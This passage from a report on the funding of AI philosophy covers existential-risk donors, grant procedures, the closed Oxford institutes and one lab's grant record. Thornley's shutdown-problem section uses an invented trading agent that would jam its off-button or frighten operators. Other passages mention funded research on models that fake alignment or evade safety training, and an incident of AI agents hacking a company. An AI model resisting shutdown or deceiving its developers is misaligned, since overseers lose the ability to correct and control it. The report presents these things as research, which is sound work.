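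The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gives about $3 million a year. Its grants range from $5,000 to $200,000 and go to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, so it suits a philosopher working alone better than the larger funders. It has paid out more in the past and is now reorganising, which may delay its grants. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, also makes grants, but it is better known for campaigning, including a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

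On these rough figures, Coefficient Giving will provide more than half of what safety funders spend in 2026. If its staff think a kind of philosophy is useless for reducing risk, the other funders together could not easily make up for the missing money.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare problems by three criteria. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, neglected if few resources go to it, and tractable if more resources would bring much progress. Open Philanthropy used these criteria to choose its causes. The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised a way of writing them as three ratios:

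> **Good done per extra dollar** = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio measures importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. When you multiply them, the terms in the middle cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a donor has $1 million and two applicants. One studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, and the donor thinks there is a 1% chance that such a loss will kill all eight billion people. The other wants to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice, which will otherwise certainly kill 100,000 people over the next ten years. These numbers are invented.

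| | Loss of control | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 100,000 |
| Importance: lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| Current spending on the problem | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Neglectedness: increase in resources from $1 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| Tractability: share of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| **Expected lives saved by $1 million** | **800** | **500** |

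The project on loss of control is expected to save more lives, even though medical advice is fifty times as neglected and ten times as tractable. But the result depends heavily on the 1% estimate. At 0.625% the projects tie, and at 0.1% the project on loss of control saves only 80 lives in expectation. Informed people give estimates of the risk from AI that range from far below 0.1% to well above 10%, so two careful donors could easily disagree about which project to fund. A tenfold mistake about tractability would matter just as much, and donors have little evidence to help them avoid one.

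The example also counts only people alive today. If a donor counts future people too, and expects a hundred of them for each person alive now, the project on loss of control saves about 800 lives on average, even when the chance of catastrophe is only 0.01%. Longtermists can therefore favour such projects at probabilities that most other donors would consider too low.

A problem becomes less neglected as funders spend more on it. In 2024, Coefficient Giving's $168 million was a far larger share of the field's budget than it would be now. If total spending on loss of control were $168 million rather than $1 billion, the same $1 million would save almost 4,800 lives instead of 800. A funder that follows the test should therefore become choosier about a problem as money flows into it, unless it comes to believe that the danger is greater or the projects are better. Coefficient Giving's staff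 do think so. They expect that AI could transform the world within a few years, and they say they are finding many opportunities that excite them.

### Objections to the test

The objection that nobody can measure such probabilities also applies to the 1%. Defenders reply that a donor who refuses to guess still has to choose, and that anyone who funds the medical project in the example is acting as if the chance were below 0.625%. This is a good reply to people who want to do without numbers, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate. People who work for safety funders usually chose the job because they worry about AI, so they may well overestimate the chance.

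A second objection is that the test leads to what philosophers call fanaticism. If enough lives are at stake, a tiny chance of saving them outweighs saving thousands of people for certain. Safety funders can answer that they don't consider the risk from AI tiny, but the chance that any one grant prevents the catastrophe is much smaller, one in ten million in the example. Some effective altruists accept that such chances can justify a grant, and others would ignore chances below some threshold, though any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

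Others object to dividing money between causes before looking at projects. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* argues that a strong project can miss out on funding because other projects in its cause are weak, and that estimates for a whole cause become outdated as the value of further work changes. It proposes comparing specific projects across causes instead. That would be fairer to unusual projects, but it takes a lot of staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on its work. Specialists in one cause can also judge its projects faster than generalists can.

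The tractability of philosophical projects is also hard to estimate. Suppose someone wants to study whose values an AI system should follow when its users disagree. Nobody can say what percentage of that question a three-year project would solve, since philosophers don't agree on what solving it would mean. A funder could instead estimate the project's practical effect, such as the chance that it changes the written principles an AI company gives its models. But this approach values philosophy only for its influence and favours questions whose answers a company could use soon. A funder could reasonably accept these limits because it aims to reduce risk, not to advance philosophy, but a philosopher who thinks the whole field has misunderstood what risk is would find it hard to give such an estimate.

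### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not need its evaluators to agree on such estimates. It uses a procedure called the S-process, short for "simulation process", which works roughly as follows:

1. An organisation applies. Its application first goes to "speculators", people whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen to approve early grants. Applicants normally need one of these grants to be sure of evaluation in the main round.
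2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, state how much good each further sum would do for each applicant. They set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them allocate a further sum.
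5. An algorithm hands out the budget in small steps. At each step, the next sum goes to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves rank highest at that point, and from there to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks it would do the most good.
6. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 to give in steps of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ada and Ben, are assessing two applicants, a technical lab and a group of philosophers. The numbers are the values each recommender places on the first, second and third $100,000.

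| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's value for money that Ada allocates | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Funder's value for money that Ben allocates | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ada's value for money to the lab | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ada's value for money to the philosophers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's value for money to the lab | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's value for money to the philosophers | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The funder values Ada's first allocation at 10 and Ben's at 9, so Ada allocates the first $100,000 and gives it to the lab. The funder values Ada's next allocation at only 7, so Ben allocates the second $100,000 and gives it to the philosophers. Ben's next allocation is valued at 6, so Ada allocates the last $100,000, again to the lab. The lab ends up with $200,000 and the philosophers with $100,000. A committee that funded only applicants whom both members rated highly would have funded neither.

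An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic recommender more than general approval, which should help unusual projects, including philosophical ones. The 2025 results fit this. The fund divided its twelve recommenders into a main track of six and two smaller tracks of three, called Freedom and Fairness. Principles of Intelligence, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from the Freedom track. However, $994,000 of the total was a matching pledge, so most of the money was still only promised.

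But the funder's curves also matter, because they determine how much each enthusiast can give. In 2025, the three Fairness recommenders, including the philosopher and AI2050 fellow Atoosa Kasirzadeh, recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected. The three Freedom recommenders allocated $13.99 million, more than three times the top of the fund's planned range. The fund warns against reading much into these totals, since recommenders often supported applications from outside their own track.

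Applications that aimed at fairness, freedom or both received $15.4 million, or 45% of the money, which is more than the Fairness recommenders' total suggests. This shows that a safety funder can put a lot of money into projects with aims other than preventing extinction. The figure does not measure spending on normative AI research, because applicants chose their own labels and the labels cover a wide range of work.

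The fund can also use the curves to work out what it would do with more money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates budgets $5 million and $15 million larger. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get $780,000 of the extra $5 million but only $950,000 of the extra $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would go from $220,000 to $1.21 million. The recommenders apparently thought that SecureBio's most valuable unfunded work would cost less than $1 million, while METR could use much more. Few other funders publish anything so specific about projects they didn't pay for, and other donors can use the list to decide where to give.

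For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has added three rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth $2 million to $4 million. The fund wants the self-enhancement round to support technical work on enhancement technologies and "philosophical research on how they should be used". It asks which ethical frameworks should guide these technologies and which would help people everywhere to thrive. The reason for this round is still existential risk, as its organisers fear that AI could replace the human species and hope that people with greater intelligence could keep pace with it.

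This is an unusually direct invitation to philosophers from a safety funder, but it concerns how people should change themselves rather than how AI systems should behave. Tallinn's own list of priorities comes closer to value alignment. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, it includes "positive moralities" alongside off-switches, liability laws, speed limits for AI and certificates for data centres. Most items on the list are ways to restrict AI, and whoever designs them will need a view on who may switch a system off and when. Philosophers could help with that question, although it isn't on the list.

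The S-process has practical drawbacks for academics. A round takes six to eight months, and researchers can apply as individuals only if a charity agrees to receive the money for them. Applying is easier for those at universities, because several labs at one university can apply separately.

### How Coefficient Giving finds its grantees

Coefficient Giving relies more on the judgement of its own staff. They usually find grantees through their own research rather than through applications, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, whereas applicants to the John Templeton Foundation can wait almost a year.

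AI changes quickly, so a researcher whose question depends on current models would rather have a funding decision in two weeks. But if the staff don't understand a project, there is no panel of specialists to argue for it. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations it already trusts to ask for more money. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Philosophers who have never worked with safety funders are less likely to get this encouragement.

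Applicants without contacts can respond to calls for proposals. In 2025 the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most called for experiments or new techniques, on topics such as ways of making models ignore their safety training, models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network. One area was mainly conceptual and invited work to clarify the arguments about risks from powerful AI. Philosophers are well trained for that, but clearer arguments about whether AI will escape human control don't settle which values it should have.

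A smaller call came closer to philosophy. Coefficient Giving planned to give $8 million to $10 million for AI that makes forecasts or supports sound reasoning, through a *Request for Proposals* that closed in February 2026. It wanted tests of whether models follow principles such as "truthfulness, meta-reasoning, or consistency". Meta-reasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, and it includes calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred claims a 70% probability, about seventy turn out to be true.

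Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about such principles for centuries. The call took the principles largely as given and asked for ways to measure or improve them. Suppose a judge asks a model whether a witness is reliable, and the evidence supports two opposite conclusions equally well. An engineer can test whether the model reports its uncertainty accurately, but a calibration score won't determine whether the model should give an opinion or leave the judge to form her own, which is a normative question.

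The terms of the call also favoured technical applicants. Coefficient Giving's examples of relevant expertise were machine learning, popular software products, forecasting experience and doctorates in fields such as statistics, cognitive science and decision science. It did not list philosophy, though it encouraged people without the usual academic credentials to apply. It expected typical grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million. Its staff also considered whether the projects might speed up AI development by producing useful training data, a risk few other funders of philosophy would consider. They decided that the benefits would probably outweigh it.

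Less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund. It kept reviewing the proposals but expected to support fewer than planned. Because the funder could change its plans quickly, applicants faced a lower chance of funding than when they applied.

Another call in 2026, from Coefficient Giving, dealt with global health and wellbeing as AI transforms society. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million to $30 million and describes a focus on risks and benefits for people in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving wanted research, policy work and field-building that would help advances in AI improve people's health, rather than new AI tools for particular diseases. This leaves some room for political philosophy, for example on what the countries that build AI owe to those that don't. The public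 funders in Australia, Britain and the United States rarely fund work on that question. But because the call was about health policy, a purely philosophical proposal would have had to show that it could improve people's health.

The grants suggest that these funders support little normative work. Open Philanthropy published a list of 25 AI grants from around 2025, and the 24 with stated amounts total $27.9 million. None of the grant titles mentions philosophy or ethics. The largest grant, $5.4 million, went to the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in the same field, received about $3 million for general support and another $441,613 for field-building. Other grants paid for training camps, policy fellowships, benchmarks and research on export controls for computer chips.

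Grants can fund philosophical work that their titles don't mention. For example, a governance centre with general support can hire a political philosopher to study what would make control over AI legitimate. The list is also short and doesn't cover the far larger sums of 2026. But if normative questions were a priority in themselves, at least one of the 25 titles would probably mention them. Safety funders have paid for philosophical institutes and prizes, mostly as separate ventures rather than through calls like these.

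### New wealth from AI companies

Funding could soon far exceed all these budgets. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. It covers giving to all causes, and nobody has committed the money. If 1% of it went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025.

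Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges could become very large gifts, but how much they are worth depends largely on Anthropic's value, and donors can take decades to give a fortune away.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In 2025 it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with the problems AI causes. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across these and other programmes.

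The grants it has announced are much smaller than these promises, and many have little to do with AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 community groups in December 2025 and $9.5 million in a second wave. Another $50 million went to 163 nonprofits, including local arts and news organisations (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The *ai safety funder bulletin* guesses that about $250 million of the foundation's 2026 spending will count as AI safety.

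The resilience programme will start with AI's effects on children, defences against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. Taylor describes the work on models as independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research on preventing safety problems. All of this could involve normative questions. For instance, a standard for how chatbots should talk to teenagers depends on how much privacy a fifteen-year-old should have from her parents. But the foundation plans to study the effects on children through "data-driven research and evaluation", which can only show how different amounts of privacy affect teenagers.

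Coefficient Giving is helping its grantees grow, partly to prepare for money from new donors. Its staff reason that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years. They say they don't know how much will arrive or when. The new donors might also have different priorities from Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn, and a few who cared about philosophy could considerably raise its share of total funding.

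Stan points out that relying on this source would make independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. Its work was supported by Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from a fortune made at Facebook. If future investigators are funded by gifts of Anthropic or OpenAI shares, a fall in the share price could cut their budgets, including a fall caused by a damning report.

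## What philosophy have the existential-risk funders paid for?

Safety funders have paid for philosophy, although none of the 25 grant titles on Open Philanthropy's list mentions it. For years they supported two institutes at the University of Oxford, where philosophers worked on AI and the far future. They have also funded a fellowship, essay contests and, more recently, research on whether AI systems have minds.

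| Recipient or scheme | Year | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | £1.6 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2018 | £13.3 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | £4 million | Open Philanthropy and two private donors, half each |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2023 | £2.07 million | Open Philanthropy |
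| Global Priorities Institute | after February 2023 | £2.40 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Philosophy fellowship | 2023 | about $60,000 per fellow | Center for AI Safety |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | $225,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Contest on automating wisdom and philosophy | 2024 | $25,000 | AI Impacts |

### Two institutes at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists about £4.2 million in funding up to 2016, most of it from a school at Oxford that the computing entrepreneur James Martin had endowed. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence and says his account is not unbiased.

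In the early years its researchers had to take whatever funding they could find. The European Union paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement. The insurer Amlin paid for a study of the risks of a whole industry relying on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg says staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

This changed after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder, and its 2018 grant was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. The grant was unrestricted and paid for work on pandemics and AI policy as well as philosophy. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

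The Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, was more conventional. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists published mainly in academic journals. It started in 2018 with £4 million, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy added £2,065,000 for running costs in February 2023, and a later Open Philanthropy record shows two further grants totalling £2,395,000.

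### Questions about very powerful AI

The research agenda in the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the largest possible effects of AI, including extinction, lasting dictatorship and utopia. Some of its questions come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Philosophers developed the theory mainly for people, but the institute wanted to use it to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. For example, if such a system always picks the action with the best expected result by its own standards, its designers may be able to predict when it would resist them.

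The agenda also asks what AI systems should be aligned with. Candidates include human preferences, though these conflict, and a moral theory. On moral theories, the institute cites two philosophers who disagree about absolute rules. Mitchell Barrington argues that an AI with rules it must never break would be safer, because no promised benefit could persuade it to cause a catastrophe. William D'Alessandro replies that a system can follow standard rule-based ethics and still be dangerous.

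A mistake here could be permanent, because the values of powerful AI systems might persist for a very long time. For example, a system that guided population policy for thousands of years and tried to maximise total happiness might choose an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one whose members thrive. Many people would consider that terrible, but philosophers have struggled to find a theory that avoids it without other unwelcome results. The institute asks whether people could leave such questions to AI or put off answering them.

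The third group of questions concerns moral status, which a being has if it matters for its own sake, as a dog does. The questions include how people should treat an AI system when they can't tell whether it has moral status, and whether safety measures could violate its rights. The agenda also covers a problem for democracy, since a digital mind might copy itself a million times before an election.

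The agenda includes some political philosophy, such as whether private companies should control the development of AI. It therefore overlaps with the work that public funders support, but its questions arise from concern about catastrophe and the long-run future rather than about how a welfare agency treats claimants.

### The shutdown problem

"The Shutdown Problem", a Global Priorities Institute working paper by Elliott Thornley, is an example of this kind of philosophy. Thornley wants an artificial agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that this is harder to build than it sounds, because agents with quite ordinary preferences will often interfere with the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so.

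A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A trading agent is designed to maximize profit. Its operators may shut it down at noon, and it can spend $1,000 trying to jam the shutdown button, an attempt that usually succeeds.

| | If it stops at noon | If it runs all day | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | $4,000 (50% chance) | $10,000 (50% chance) | $7,000 |
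| Jams the button | $3,000 (10% chance) | $9,000 (90% chance) | $8,400 |

An agent that maximises expected profit will jam the shutdown button. The designers could make the agent treat a shutdown as if it were worth $12,000, but then it would have a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening its operators. They could also make the two outcomes exactly equal in value, but if a client then offered an extra $10, the agent would have a reason to stay on.

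In a follow-up paper, Thornley proposes an agent that does not rank every pair of outcomes. People sometimes don't either. A student who can't choose between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if a law firm offers her another $100 a year. If she had been indifferent, she would have chosen law for the extra $100.

Thornley's agent would prefer more profit to less between days of the same length, but would have no preference between stopping at noon and running all day. It therefore compares the two rows of the table one column at a time. Jamming the button reduces its profit from $4,000 to $3,000 if it stops at noon, and from $10,000 to $9,000 if it runs all day. Since jamming is worse in both cases, the agent doesn't jam the button.

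One objection is that anybody could exploit such an agent. It might swap a full day with $10,000 for a noon shutdown, because it has no preference between them, and then swap the shutdown for a full day with $9,000. It would end up $1,000 poorer. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such losses, and conclude that they will behave as if they maximise expected utility, a measure of how much they value each outcome. Adam Bales concluded in another Global Priorities Institute paper, "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?", that this argument fails. An agent can avoid the loss in this example by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

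It is less clear that developers can train a large model to have such preferences. Thornley and several co-authors have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave in roughly this way, but that is only weak evidence that the training would work on a system that runs a company's accounts.

An agent that met all three of Thornley's conditions would obey a dictator who seized the company and ordered it to shut down, even if it was helping journalists. The Canberra team that studied legitimate power would ask whether the dictator had any right to give the order. A researcher on fairness might ask who receives the trading profits and who bears the losses. Thornley sets these questions aside to solve a problem that arises however they are answered, since even a legitimate government cannot control an AI system that jams its shutdown button. His problem is also easier to make progress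 on in one respect, because other people can check a proof.

### A fellowship and two contests

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, paid about a dozen philosophers to work on the risks of advanced AI for seven months in 2023. Thornley was one of them. Two others, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argued that language-model agents make a catastrophe less likely, because they store their goals and plans in ordinary language that people can read. The argument is weaker if a model's real reasons differ from what it writes down.

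Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, also in 2023, offered prizes for essays on when AI as capable as people might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Six essays won between $25,000 and $50,000 each. The judges wanted arguments rather than experiments, but much of the work was closer to economics, forecasting or computer science than to academic philosophy.

AI Impacts, a research project with roots in the Future of Humanity Institute, ran a smaller contest on whether AI could take over the work of philosophers. The top award, $7,000, went to Rudolf Laine for an essay on wisdom, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts awards $25k for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy*. The question matters in practice because, if AI speeds up engineering much more than moral thinking, people may have to decide how to use very powerful systems before working out what they want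 from them. AI that reasons well about ethics could help, but people could trust it only if they had some way to recognise good moral reasoning.

### Money for research on AI minds

Researchers use the term "digital minds" for computer systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has long funded work on minds, but safety funders came to the subject later. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy announced a "Digital Sentience Consortium" with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures (*Digital sentience funding opportunities*, 2025). The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes the consortium's call for proposals as the first large one specifically for research and practical work on AI consciousness and moral status. After the round closed, Longview was seeking donors for about $2.5 million of projects it had already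 vetted, according to Granted AI.

The next call, Longview's *Request for Proposals: Research and Applied Work on Digital Minds*, closed in July 2026. Longview expected most project grants to start between $50,000 and $2 million. It also offered research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years, and shorter fellowships for people changing careers. It named Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, and New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy as examples of organisations that such money could help create. Longview's fellows receive funding to attend the center's annual summit.

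Longview preferred philosophical work on how society should respond to AI systems, on strategic choices for the field, and on valence, which is what makes an experience good or bad for the one who has it. Valence matters because a system could in principle be conscious without enjoying or minding anything, and it would then be hard to say how anyone could harm it. Longview was less likely to fund pure philosophy of mind. Its research fellowships were for people with doctorates in computing, neuroscience, law, medicine or applied social science, so philosophers normally had to apply for a project grant or a career fellowship instead.

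Compared with 2025, Longview had become more interested in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status or only seem to, according to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*. Longview also wanted more research on whether models can report accurately on their own states. A model trained on human writing can produce a moving description of sadness whether or not it feels anything, so researchers need a way to check such reports against what happens inside the model.

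Longview told applicants that the ideal candidate would understand how digital minds bear on existential risk. Protecting digital minds and reducing existential risk can conflict. A company that worries about catastrophe may want to test, alter and shut down its models freely, and some of this could wrong the models if they have interests. Longview also feared that excessive sympathy for AI systems could stop people from taking precautions.

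Some AI companies now work on the subject themselves. Anthropic hired a researcher on AI welfare, Kyle Fish, and had Eleos assess the welfare of one of its models. The Astera Institute, which took over The Navigation Fund's work on digital sentience, plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years studying how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligence, the newsletter reports. This work, like the brain experiments that the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded, could bear on whether machines are conscious.

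### How the Oxford institutes closed

The Future of Humanity Institute still had money when it closed on April 16, 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising funds and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg says a large part of the £13.3 million grant went unspent because of the hiring freezes and the faculty's limited administrative capacity.

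In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. In its statement, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how to organise its research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work.

Former staff say the faculty smothered them with rules. They joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into their account. But some of them also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that the institute suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who set up its programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In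 2023 the university suspended Bostrom and investigated him over a racist email he had sent in 1996. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and, by his account, told him that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure. Ough's article relies mostly on former staff because the chair of the faculty declined an interview. The magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy.

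The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty and was able to keep hiring. Ough calls it "more academically legible" than its neighbour. It closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason for closing and says that a community of researchers will continue many of its projects.

Most of the people stayed in related work. The Future of Humanity Institute's largest team had already left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and the philosopher Toby Ord moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Two former members of the Global Priorities Institute, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, write the Digital Minds Newsletter. Open Philanthropy has funded some of the places these researchers moved to, and grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and a governance initiative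 at the Oxford Martin School are among the largest on its recent list. This keeps the researchers employed, but a governance centre is less suited to work on population ethics.

### The FTX collapse and other costs of having few donors

For most of 2022, the field seemed likely to gain a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund to improve the long-run future. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. Ough writes that people in the Oxford office travelled to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. The fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that greatly changed its estimates of the danger from AI.

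FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days and warned that many grantees would not receive the money they expected. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other offers. Lawyers for the bankrupt company also set out to recover, for FTX's customers, money that grantees had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that passed some of Open Philanthropy's grants on to the Global Priorities Institute, agreed to return about $27 million. The lawyers also looked into $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

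Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply to it for help, and its AI Worldviews Contest took over the idea behind the cancelled prizes. This limited the damage but left the field more dependent on one funder. The risk became clear in 2024, when Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore funding research on the moral status of digital minds, but Good Ventures, their main source of money, declined. Researchers in the area had to look elsewhere for funding until October 2025, when Good Ventures became willing to consider it again.

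A small field also suffers when one institution fails, because its researchers have few other places to work. Few departments would have hired someone to study the shutdown problem or the value of the far future. When the donors and the host university fell out, the host had more power. Ough reports that the Future of Humanity Institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and that the request was badly received.

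Having many funders also has drawbacks. Before Open Philanthropy's grants, the institute had several sources of income and spent part of its time on insurance and human enhancement to keep that income. A single generous donor freed it from that work. The safest arrangement would be several donors who each give unrestricted money, but few philosophers have had that.

### Did the donors pay for agreement?

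Critics suspect that safety funders paid for this philosophy because it supported what they already believed. The Global Priorities Institute defined its mission as helping people do the most good, "where good is understood in impartial terms". People who think they owe more to their own children or country than to strangers in the far future would reject that starting point. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, one of the institute's best-known papers, argues that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Donors who already gave on that basis could cite the paper to justify their giving.

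Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge wrote a paper criticising the study of existential risk as undemocratic and too dependent on a few contested moral ideas. In 2021 they said that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, partly for fear of losing funding. Their account is evidence of researchers' fears rather than of any funder's conduct, but such fear can discourage criticism even if donors are tolerant.

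The donors can reply that they have also funded their critics. The Global Priorities Institute wrote in its agenda that it is "just as interested" in work that carefully argues against the risks from AI, and it employed David Thorstad, who wrote several such papers. One of them, "High Risk, Low Reward", challenges the calculations used to justify spending on existential risk.

In a simple version of Thorstad's argument, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value, *v*. If people make it through this century, the expected value of all the centuries from this one on is *v* ÷ *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*, so:

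> **Gain** = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

If the risk of human extinction is constant from century to century, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. At 20% per century, halving it adds a 10% chance of an expected five more centuries, which is worth half a century. At 1%, halving it adds a 0.5% chance of an expected hundred more centuries, which is also worth half a century. People who think the danger is high therefore can't conclude that reducing it is worth more, because the same danger would probably destroy humanity later anyway.

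Half a century of human life is still worth a great deal, but far less than the vast future that many longtermists' arguments rely on. They can answer that existential risk will fall sharply if humanity survives the next century or two, perhaps because people will have learned to control dangerous technology or settled other planets. Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting this are weak.

Open Philanthropy has also supported sceptics. Its newsletter described one grantee, Arvind Narayanan, as a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a project that attacks exaggerated claims about AI. Open Philanthropy also awarded $37,500 in its 2023 contest to an essay that estimated a less than 1% chance that a model would, by default, only pretend to share its developers' goals.

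These examples show that the donors will pay people who think they have misjudged the size of a risk. They are weaker evidence that the donors will pay people who reject the whole approach, since Thorstad's argument, like the donors' own, relies on multiplying values by probabilities. The Global Priorities Institute did publish a working paper by Karri Heikkinen, an outside contributor, on moral views in which small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large loss to one person. But hosting a working paper costs much less than the salary the institute paid Thorstad.

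## What does one philosophy lab's grant record show?

Seth Lazar's MINT Lab has received money from nearly every kind of funder that supports philosophers of AI. Lazar's public *Curriculum Vitae* lists the amount of each grant and often its terms, so readers can check whether the lab's research questions changed as its funders changed.

### Ten AI grants from 2019 to 2024

Lazar launched the lab under its present name in April 2022, so the first three grants in the table are older than the lab.

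| Year | Funder | Project | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Australian National University (ANU) | Humanising Machine Intelligence | AU$5,500,000 | Internal grant shared by ten lead researchers |
| 2019 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence | US$233,680 | Project grant, July 2021 to June 2024 |
| 2021 | Australian Research Council (ARC) | Automatic Authorities: Charting a Course for Legitimate AI | AU$1,020,698 | Personal fellowship, April 2022 to July 2026 |
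| 2022 | ARC, Insurance Australia Group and ANU | Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of AI | AU$496,042, AU$350,000 and AU$100,000 | Joint project with the insurer, February 2023 to February 2026 |
| 2022 | Google | Social Ontology of Large Language Models | US$10,000 | Unrestricted gift |
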